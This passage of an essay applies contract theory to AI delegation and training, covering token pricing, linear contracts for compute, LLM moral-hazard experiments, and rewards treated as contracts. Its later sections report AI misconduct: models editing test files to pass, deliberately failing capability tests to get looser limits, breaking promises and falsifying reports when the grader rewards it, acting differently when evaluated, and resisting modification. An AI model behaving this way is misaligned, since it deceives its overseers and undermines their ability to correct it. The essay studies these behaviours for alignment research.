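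The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. If the first example stopped after 500 rounds, she would gain nothing over a fixed bonus. If it lasted 2,000 rounds, the agent would make no effort in the last 1,000, and her average would fall to 1.25. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that her guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

A principal who is trying to learn the response function has a different problem, because a mean-based agent's behaviour lags behind his pay. Suppose she pays the agent in the original example a bonus of 50 for 500 rounds and then nothing. He keeps working for another 500 rounds, and she might conclude that he works for free. If she instead pays nothing for 500 rounds and then offers 30, he shirks for another 2,500 rounds, and she might conclude that 30 is too little. She can't learn from either trial what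 he would do under a permanent bonus.

### Agents with a mistaken model of their work

An agent can also respond consistently to the current contract and still be wrong about what his actions achieve. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tasks with several steps. The agent misjudges how his actions change the situation, while the principal knows their true effects. She starts with a finite list of models that he might hold. In each episode she draws one according to her current beliefs, offers the contract that would be best if he held that model, and revises her beliefs based on what he does. Learning is much easier for her than it would be if she saw only outcomes, because she sees his actions.

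Yılmaz and colleagues first compared the best contracts for agents with correct and mistaken models in 20 randomly generated tasks, each with five situations, three actions and three steps. The principal promised more to agents with mistaken models but paid them less, and she earned more. She can promise large sums for results that the agent wrongly thinks are likely.

An agent's mistake about how often work succeeds can help or hurt the principal. If the agent in the original example believes that work succeeds 90% of the time instead of 80%, a bonus of 20 is enough to motivate him, and the principal keeps 64. He earns 6 on average after the cost of effort, less than the 8 he would get by shirking. If he believes that work succeeds only 60% of the time, he needs a bonus of 50, and she keeps 40, the same as if she paid no bonus.

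The principal cannot use outcomes alone to distinguish the overconfident agent from one who judges his chances correctly but whose work costs 8 instead of 10. Both start to work at a bonus of 20, so their response functions are identical, and the difference does not matter while the overconfident agent's beliefs stay the same. But if he discovers his true success rate, he will stop working for 20, and the principal's profit will fall from 64 to 32.

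## Contracts for AI work, and how language models respond to them

When a firm or a program supplies AI work, the buyer is the principal and the supplier is the agent. The buyer sees the answer but not which model wrote it or how much computing it took. Contract theory applies directly to the supplier, which pays for the computing and collects the fee. A language model whose instructions merely describe a payoff is a different kind of agent, and only experiments can show whether it responds as the theory predicts.

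### Paying by the token

Suppose a buyer pays 5 cents for an answer from a large model, which costs the supplier 2 cents to produce. A small model could write an answer of the same length for 0.2 cents. If the supplier secretly uses the small model, it saves 1.8 cents and still collects the 5. The buyer would find it hard to detect the substitution from the answers alone. Paying by the token also rewards length. If the price of a token exceeds its cost, every extra token adds to the supplier's profit, whether or not it improves the answer.

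The same problem arises when one AI program delegates part of a task to another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a supervising program often cannot easily check intermediate work, and that the program doing the work may disclose only some of the information it has.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proposed paying for measured quality instead. Suppose an automatic check passes 80% of the large model's answers and 50% of the small model's. By the earlier bonus formula, the buyer must pay 1.8/(0.8 − 0.5) = 6 cents per passing answer to make the large model worth using, which averages 4.8 cents per answer.

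That calculation requires the supplier's costs, which the buyer rarely knows. If she knows only that the large model costs at most 2 cents, she must allow for the small one being free. She then pays 2/0.3 = 6.67 cents for each pass, which raises her average payment by 11%. Saig and colleagues call a contract "cost-robust" if it works for any costs within known limits. They show that the best such contracts correspond to statistical tests that distinguish the intended model from all the cheaper ones at once. In their experiments, these contracts cost the buyer only slightly more than contracts designed with the supplier's costs fully known.

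Human inspectors and the best AI judges check quality accurately but are expensive, while cheap measures such as the length of an answer are unreliable. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* describes contracts in which the buyer runs a cheap check first and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a detailed inspection.

### How much computing a share of the value buys

A supplier often decides both which model to use and how long it should work on a problem. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study both choices under a linear contract, which gives the supplier a fixed share α of the value of its work. They measure quality as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and each percentage point is worth 1 to the buyer.

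Quality rises with the number of tokens *x*, but each extra token helps less than the one before:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs *c*, the supplier chooses *x* to maximise αq(x) − cx. The solution follows in three steps:

1. The supplier adds tokens until the next one earns only what it costs, so αMk · e^(−kx) = c.
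2. Let τ = c/(Mk). If α is at most τ, even the first token loses money and the supplier does nothing. Above τ, it uses ln(α/τ)/k tokens and produces a quality of M(1 − τ/α).
3. The buyer keeps (1 − α) · M(1 − τ/α). This is highest when α = √τ, where it equals M(1 − √τ)².

The last expression has the same form as Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts, with M as the average output and Mτ as the cost. For a model with M = 80 and τ = 0.04, the best share is 0.2:

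| Supplier's share | Quality | Cost of tokens | Supplier's payoff | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 51.2 |
| 0.4 | 72 | 7.4 | 21.4 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 76.8 | 10.3 | 66.5 | 0 |

The last row shows the first best, a total of 66.5. A share of 0.2 produces a total of 58.9, because the supplier stops at a quality of 64 even though further tokens would be worth more than they cost. The buyer could get the whole 66.5 by selling the project to the supplier, if the supplier could pay in advance.

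A fixed cost of checking each result reduces what the buyer keeps without changing the best share. Here, she should therefore hire the supplier only if checking costs less than 51.2.

### When the supplier switches models

Now suppose the supplier can choose between a weaker, cheaper model and a stronger, more expensive one. Its payoff from either model, once α exceeds that model's τ, is

M[α − τ − τ · ln(α/τ)]

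As α rises, this payoff grows at a rate equal to the quality the model produces. If the stronger model has the higher τ, its payoff becomes positive only at a larger share, but then grows faster. The supplier switches to the stronger model at the share where the two payoffs are equal, which Sreenivas and Larson call θ. If the stronger model has the lower τ, the supplier uses it at every share that makes any work worthwhile.

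To find realistic values of M and *k*, they ran six small open-weight models on two sets of test questions, one in mathematics and one covering many subjects. They recorded how many questions each model answered correctly within each token budget. The formula fitted the results closely once they allowed for an initial stretch in which a model uses tokens but produces no answers. In mathematics, this stretch ranged from 134 to 1,009 tokens. The supplier must pay for these tokens too, which can delay the switch.

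One pair is the Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters. The next table uses their fitted values for mathematics, and a token from the larger model costs four times as much as one from the smaller. The predicted switch comes at a share of 0.367.

| Supplier's share | Model used | Accuracy | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| Just below 0.367 | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
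| 0.367 | Larger | 70% | 45 |
| 0.50 | Larger | 74% | 37 |

If the supplier had only the larger model, the best share would be about 0.23, but at that share this supplier uses the smaller one. The buyer has to offer 0.367 to get the larger model, and she loses a third of her payoff if she offers slightly less. This is similar to the original example, in which the agent starts to work at a bonus of 25.

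### Can the two sides learn these choices?

Sreenivas and Larson first trained a bandit algorithm to act as the supplier. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a randomly chosen share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and saw its profit on 16 questions. The shares at which it switched models were usually within 10–15% of the predicted ones. For the Llama pair, it switched at 0.409 instead of the predicted 0.367. For one pair, the formula predicted no switch at any share up to 1, and the algorithm always used the weaker model.

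They then fixed the trained supplier's behaviour and had a second algorithm, UCB, learn as the buyer. It chose among 21 shares over 3,000 episodes, with only its own payoff as feedback each time. The share it settled on was close to the theoretical best for the Llama models, and results for other pairings were similar.

Even a modest error by the supplier can reduce what the buyer keeps. Suppose she can offer only shares that are multiples of 0.05. If the supplier switches from the smaller model at 0.367, her best offer is 0.40, and she keeps about 43. A supplier that switches at 0.409 would still use the smaller model at 0.40, so she would have to offer 0.45 and would keep about 40.

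The experiment shows that simple algorithms can find the best responses in this model, but it is an easy case for the buyer because the supplier could not hold back to influence later offers, as a forward-looking agent might. Sreenivas and Larson also set the token costs themselves, and for most pairings they chose a cost for the stronger model that would produce a switch, which actual prices might not do.

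In a further test, they replaced the supplier's algorithm with a larger language model. They gave the model the costs, the share on offer and the results of its last 20 decisions, and asked it to maximise profit. All three models tested chose the stronger option more often as the share rose. Two also chose it too often below the switching point, and all three bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

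### Do models follow the payoffs they are given?

In that test, the language model chose on a supplier's behalf. Other researchers treat the model itself as the agent and describe a payoff to it. In an early example, *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 served a customer whose wishes conflicted with the values of the company running the service. One task was to choose between a Tesla and a Porsche. The models' choices varied with what each side knew, and the values they had acquired earlier could override the customer's preference.

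Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested the theory's numerical predictions. The experiment is based on Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit. Two agents each choose from a set of options, one of which is unsafe. Neither can tell which of its own options is unsafe, but at a cost *k* it can check the other's options and post a warning. An agent that does this gives up a reward of 0.35 for answering a question of its own.

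In the main test, a script controlled the other agent, so that the team succeeded if and only if the model helped. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. The model also got 0.15 whatever it did. Helping therefore earned it α + 0.15 − k, and not helping earned it 0.35 + 0.15. Helping pays when

α > 0.35 + k

For instance, at a cost of 0.10, the model should help only if its share is above 0.45. Helping is worthwhile for the pair at any share, because it costs 0.45 in total and produces 1.

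Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, using nine values of *k*. Three of the models switched between helping and not helping close to the predicted boundary. The table gives the average distance between the predicted share and the share at which the model helped half the time, followed by how often it helped near the boundary.

| Model | Average error | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 |
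|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every combination of cost and share. Muse helped more often when its share was larger, but Fable's rate barely changed, and it helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping did not raise its payoff. Fable answered every separate question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misunderstood them. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

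A small average error can also hide behaviour that the theory does not predict. Opus helped in 46.3% of all the cases where helping was unprofitable, but in only 15% of those just below the boundary, so it must have helped more often in some cases where its loss was larger. A principal who tested only shares near the boundary would miss this behaviour.

### The same models in a freer game

In another test, Malenfant let two copies of a model play the whole game, each receiving half the reward for success. If the cost of helping is below 0.30, both copies do better when both help than when both refuse. But once the cost exceeds 0.15, each would gain by refusing while the other helped.

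| Model | Helped at a cost of 0 | At 0.15 | At 0.30 | At 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 99% | 70% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 87% | 46% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 77% | 52% | 8% | 3% |
| Fable 5 | 56% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Fable, which almost always helped the scripted partner, rarely helped here once helping had a cost. One possible reason is uncertainty about whether its partner would help. At a cost of 0.10, helping is worthwhile only if the partner helps at least 90% of the time. A principal who had measured Fable's response in the first game would have made poor predictions of its behaviour in the second. Muse's decline is partly due to its failure to give a valid answer most of the time at high costs.

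Malenfant also had models revise their own instructions to raise the game's score. Rewarding the outcome raised Muse's team success from 22.2% to 100% without producing the intended action, as Muse's rate of helping fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest displayed value, and the revised instructions exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

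In *The AI agent's dilemma*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) had language models act as both principals and agents. As Malenfant describes it, the principals chose between contracts based on enforceable incentives, trust or bonuses, and the agents chose how much costly effort to supply. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to trust. Both principals and agents came closer to the theoretical equilibrium when they deliberated more.

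### Promising a bonus and providing more computing

In these games, the payoffs determine which option is best. A promised bonus on an ordinary task may not change the best option in this way. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave language models 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents, under four conditions that varied the instructions and resources. Some instructions were neutral, while others told the model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". With standard resources, a small model had one attempt and up to 1,200 tokens for thinking. With extra resources, a larger model with up to 3,000 thinking tokens took the more valuable tasks, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed.

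| Instructions | Resources | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Standard | 90.0% | 0.82 |
| Bonus | Standard | 86.7% | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Extra | 100% | 3.96 |
| Bonus | Extra | 100% | 3.71 |

The bonus wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). This is only weak evidence that such wording never matters, because the small model solved nearly everything except the 15 scheduling tasks. It solved nine of those with neutral instructions and eight with the bonus wording, so only a large effect would have been visible. The model also received no actual bonus, so the wording could change its beliefs but not its reward or its abilities.

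Extra resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100%, but this was not a response to pay. Su used a different language model, gave it more time to think and let it try again. In terms of the basic moral hazard model, these resources changed the probability of success for a given action. The experiment doesn't show that the agent chose a different action because of a reward. If the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, it alone would raise success from 60% to 84%.

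The extra resources were also poor value on these tasks, since they cost almost five times as much. Su calculated that they would have been worth the cost only if the small model had succeeded less than 21% of the time.

Computing power could serve as a reward if an agent earned it through good work and could use it later. To test whether agents respond to this reward, an experimenter would have to give every agent the same model, thinking budget and number of attempts on the current task, but let only some of them earn more computing power for later tasks. Any difference in success on the current task would then come from the incentive.

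## Training rewards in place of payments

A developer can describe a payoff to a language model, and it also controls the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On one view, the developer is a principal, the model is its agent, and the scoring rule is the contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a reward function, like a contract, almost never covers every circumstance. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go in circles hitting the targets that earned points, without finishing the race. Reward functions have gaps because designers cannot foresee everything, adding detail takes more effort, and some of what designers care about is too hard to express as a reward. Human contracts have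 the same gaps, but law and custom help to fill them. For example, a removal worker paid by the box will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention.

They also translate the sale of a project into training rewards. A system that tags photographs for a social network could earn reward for the network's growth, advertising revenue and publicity, as well as for accurate tags. They note that employment seems different because people come with their own aims, whereas a designer chooses the machine's. But a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

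In a debate about AI risk around 2020, Robin Hanson argued that principal-agent economics gave no reason to expect enormous losses from delegating to more intelligent agents. Others replied that most models in the field assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, is at least as capable as the agent, and can have the contract enforced. A modeller could add a catastrophic action that the principal had overlooked, but the model would then produce a catastrophe only because the modeller had assumed one.

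### When reward is free

A training reward is a number, so it costs the developer almost nothing. In the original example, the principal paid a bonus of 25 for success and kept 60. If a score could motivate the agent equally well, the principal would keep the whole 80. Rewards can also be negative, so they have no floor and the agent earns no rent. The participation constraint has no clear counterpart, because a model in training has no outside option, although *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the model as implicitly accepting or rejecting the contract.

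However, using rewards that cost the principal no money removes a useful restraint. Suppose the agent in the original example can also tamper with the test that records success. Tampering costs the agent 20 and makes the test record a success every time, but the project then succeeds only 40% of the time.

| Reward for recorded success | Agent's choice | Recorded success | Real success | Apparent profit if reward is money | Apparent profit if reward is free |
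|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Shirk | 40% | 40% | 32 | 40 |
| 40 | Work | 80% | 80% | 48 | 80 |
| 60 | Tamper | 100% | 40% | 40 | 100 |

Of these three rewards, a principal who pays money would choose 40, while a developer whose reward is free would choose 60 and get half as many real successes.

In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work out the best reward under such a penalty. The model maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence, so the divergence acts like a cost of effort. Its probability of giving response *y* is then proportional to

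(original probability of *y*) · e^(r(y)/β)

In their example, a model originally gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2, and β is 1. If the developer uses the user's values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%, so the user's true values are not the best rewards.

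Wang and colleagues prove that, when rewards must lie between zero and some maximum, the best rule gives the maximum to every response whose value is above a threshold and zero to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value of the responses that the rule produces. The maximum must be modest, because a higher one lets the model move further from its original behaviour, towards responses that score well but may be worse or incoherent.

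Mirrlees's severe penalties are also much less effective in training. With the cutoff at −5, a shirking agent would incur the penalty once in 3.5 million attempts. A training process that adjusts the model only in response to scores the model has received would almost never apply the penalty.

Training, unlike pay, can also change what the agent prefers. A bonus leaves the agent's dislike of work intact, but training might produce a model that works without reward, or one that cares about reward itself. AISI notes that most economic models do not let one party modify the other's utility function in response to its past actions. Training can do this, so an AI model aware of its training may act to avoid modification.

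### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, put hidden preferences and hidden abilities into one model. An agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs, and the quality of the information it will receive. The interaction has four steps:

1. The agent makes a report about its type. In practice, this could be a set of test scores, an interview or a record of past behaviour.
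2. Following a rule announced in advance, the developer recommends what to do and sets a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity forbids the action.
3. The agent receives private information about the situation and acts.
4. The agent gets its own payoff plus the reward. The developer gets the value of the action and pays nothing for the reward.

Only an agent with the required ability can pass a test, but a capable agent can also do badly on purpose. Each type can therefore imitate only types that are no more capable than itself.

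Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. The developer loses nothing by considering only rules under which every agent reports its type truthfully and follows the recommendation. Given any other rule, the developer can work out what each type would do under it, then instead ask for the type and recommend that behaviour. An agent that gained by lying under the new rule could have gained under the old one by copying the other type's message. The principle narrows the search for a good rule, but the developer must still deter an agent from misreporting its type and then disobeying the recommendation.

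Rewards cannot support every recommendation. Suppose types A and B can imitate each other, and the developer intends the first to take action *a* and the second to take action *b*. If they receive no further information, honest reporting requires

U_A(a) + U_B(b) ≥ U_A(b) + U_B(a)

where U is an agent's payoff before reward. The rewards cancel when we add the two agents' incentive constraints, so no reward can rescue a plan that fails this test. With more types, the same test applies to every cycle in which each type can imitate the next. If B cannot imitate A, there is no cycle, and a large enough reward for reporting A makes both honest.

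### When tests separate aligned from misaligned models

In the main application, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent sees and the developer doesn't. A misaligned agent prefers an action that is too high by *b*, its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers. The developer can cap the action, for example with a spending limit. If all values of the right action are equally likely and the agent can reach the cap, the best cap for a known bias is 1 − *b*.

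Suppose a model is equally likely to have a bias of 0.1 or 0.4, so the developer would like caps of 0.9 and 0.6. Whether a test helps depends on which model is more capable:

- **The less biased model is more capable.** It passes a test that the other cannot, and earns the looser cap. The developer does as well as if it knew the biases.
- **The more biased model is more capable.** It would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. If the developer can only set caps, testing is useless, and the best policy is one cap for both, at 1 − √(average b²), or about 0.71.
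- **Both are equally capable.** Each can pass any test the other can. The best policy is again a single cap of 0.71, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permitted actions does better.

The second result holds only if the developer can offer no reward besides permission. Lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the more biased model's payoff by about 0.13. By the cycle condition, the developer could offer slightly more than that as a reward for passing the test, and the less capable model could not claim it. This fails in the third case because the tighter cap would reduce the less biased model's payoff by only 0.04, so that model would take the same reward. The developer can therefore use rewards to reveal a misaligned model that has an ability to demonstrate, but not to separate these two equally capable models in the way it wants.

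This assumes that the agent values the reward and that the developer can reward the right things. Rewards achieve nothing if the developer can measure neither the action nor the situation, and could achieve the first best if it could measure both exactly.

### Actions the developer has not thought of

The caps work because the developer knows which actions are dangerous. Carroll's linear contract does not require this knowledge, but its guarantee fails if the agent can gain from an action that causes great harm.

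AISI's open question is how to weigh that danger against the model's usefulness. Suppose a model produces work worth 80 per task with broad permissions and 50 with narrow ones, but broad permissions could lead to a loss of 100,000. Broad permissions are worthwhile only if that loss occurs less than once in about 3,300 tasks. Carroll's criterion would rule them out however small the probability, because it depends only on the worst case. To apply a criterion that weighs probabilities, the developer would have to estimate this one, and would need about 10,000 trials without such a loss to be 95% confident that it was low enough. The model would also have to behave in those trials as it would in real work.

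### Reward hacking as neglect of unmeasured tasks

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is an unavoidable result of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. A model divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the score covers only some of them. The model gives each quality the weight

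- λr + (1 − λ)w if the score covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

where *w* is the quality's true importance, *r* is its weight in the score, and λ is how far the score, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model. Unmeasured qualities then receive too little effort.

For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort put into it, and the score gives the measured one its correct weight. With 100 units of effort, the model chooses:

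| λ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

This accounts well for some familiar faults in language models. If raters reward long or flattering answers more than the developer would, the model's answers will become too long and too flattering.

The argument's more precise predictions are weaker. Wang and Huang divide the model's weight on each quality by its true importance to get a "distortion index", and conclude that a measured quality gets too much effort only if the score overweights it. The table gives a counterexample, in which the score weights the measured quality correctly but effort on it still rises from 50 to 80. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The index also equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality,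 so it cannot show which of them the model will neglect most.

The claim that neglect is unavoidable also depends on the fixed budget, which makes all tasks compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks can instead complement each other, in which case rewarding one also improves the other. For instance, training a model to write code that passes tests might also make the code clearer.

If one in five pairs of a model's tools interacts, ten tools create at least 19 qualities to check, and a hundred create at least 1,090. Two checks per tool would cover all the qualities with ten tools but only 18% with a hundred. This assumes that every quality needs its own check, but one test of a finished program can catch many faulty interactions at once.

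Neglect is only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how learned shortcuts can generalise into deception and manipulation of oversight. The multitask model covers how an agent divides its effort, but leaves out actions that alter the agent's own evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting an evaluation to degrading it, but offer only a partial analysis.

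### Whether models respond to reward as such

Seeking a high score and trying to help the developer lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded one behaviour and the company's leadership or users preferred the opposite. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then behaves as its own grader prefers, the model is responding to its beliefs about what earns reward.

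They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run without safety training. The first tests used trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it did so:

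| Version | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version showed a similarly large difference in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. These are better tests of incentives than Su's comparison of models with different resources, because both copies started from the same model and had the same task. The researchers tried to change only what the copies believed about who preferred what.

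The method also detected a stronger response in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the test files. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

The evidence for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. In two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and less consistent. The experiment also cannot show why a model follows the grader. The model might value reward for its own sake, or expect high scores to protect it from modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models may pursue goals close to reward instead of reward itself. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*,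 more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If a model does want reward, the developer could use it as an incentive after training. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving models what they want when it is easy to provide, and withholding it if someone notices them acting dangerously. If a dangerous action is worth *g* to the model and the developer would notice it with probability *d*, the reward must be worth at least *g*/*d* to the model to deter it. The developer may be unable to offer that much, even if the reward is easy to provide, because an easily satisfied model soon stops valuing more of it.

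### What carries over from the results on learning

The learning algorithms assume that an agent's responses are stable, and a saved model fits that assumption better than an employee does. The developer can run the model thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials, so no copy knows what the others have revealed. A copy may still guess that its results will affect how the developer treats later copies, which brings back the ratchet effect. Anthropic also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

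An agent's responses change while training continues, as the two versions of o3 show. The monotonicity lemma then fails too, because training under one contract may change the agent's costs before training under the next begins.

The algorithms also assume that the principal sees the true outcome. This is reasonable when the agent cannot alter the check, for example when a separate program verifies a mathematical proof. The assumption fails for a model that edits its own tests, and more data then makes the developer more confident in the wrong reward. In the tampering example, the developer would still see a perfect record at a reward of 60 after a million trials.

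A failed trial in a simulation uses little more than computing time, so a developer can run far more trials there than an employer could. In real use, one mistake can outweigh all the ordinary gains. With three outcomes whose values span a range of 100, the general rate implies that it takes about 10⁸ rounds to bring the average loss down to 1, ignoring constants. If one of the outcomes is a loss of 100,000, it takes about 10²⁰ rounds.
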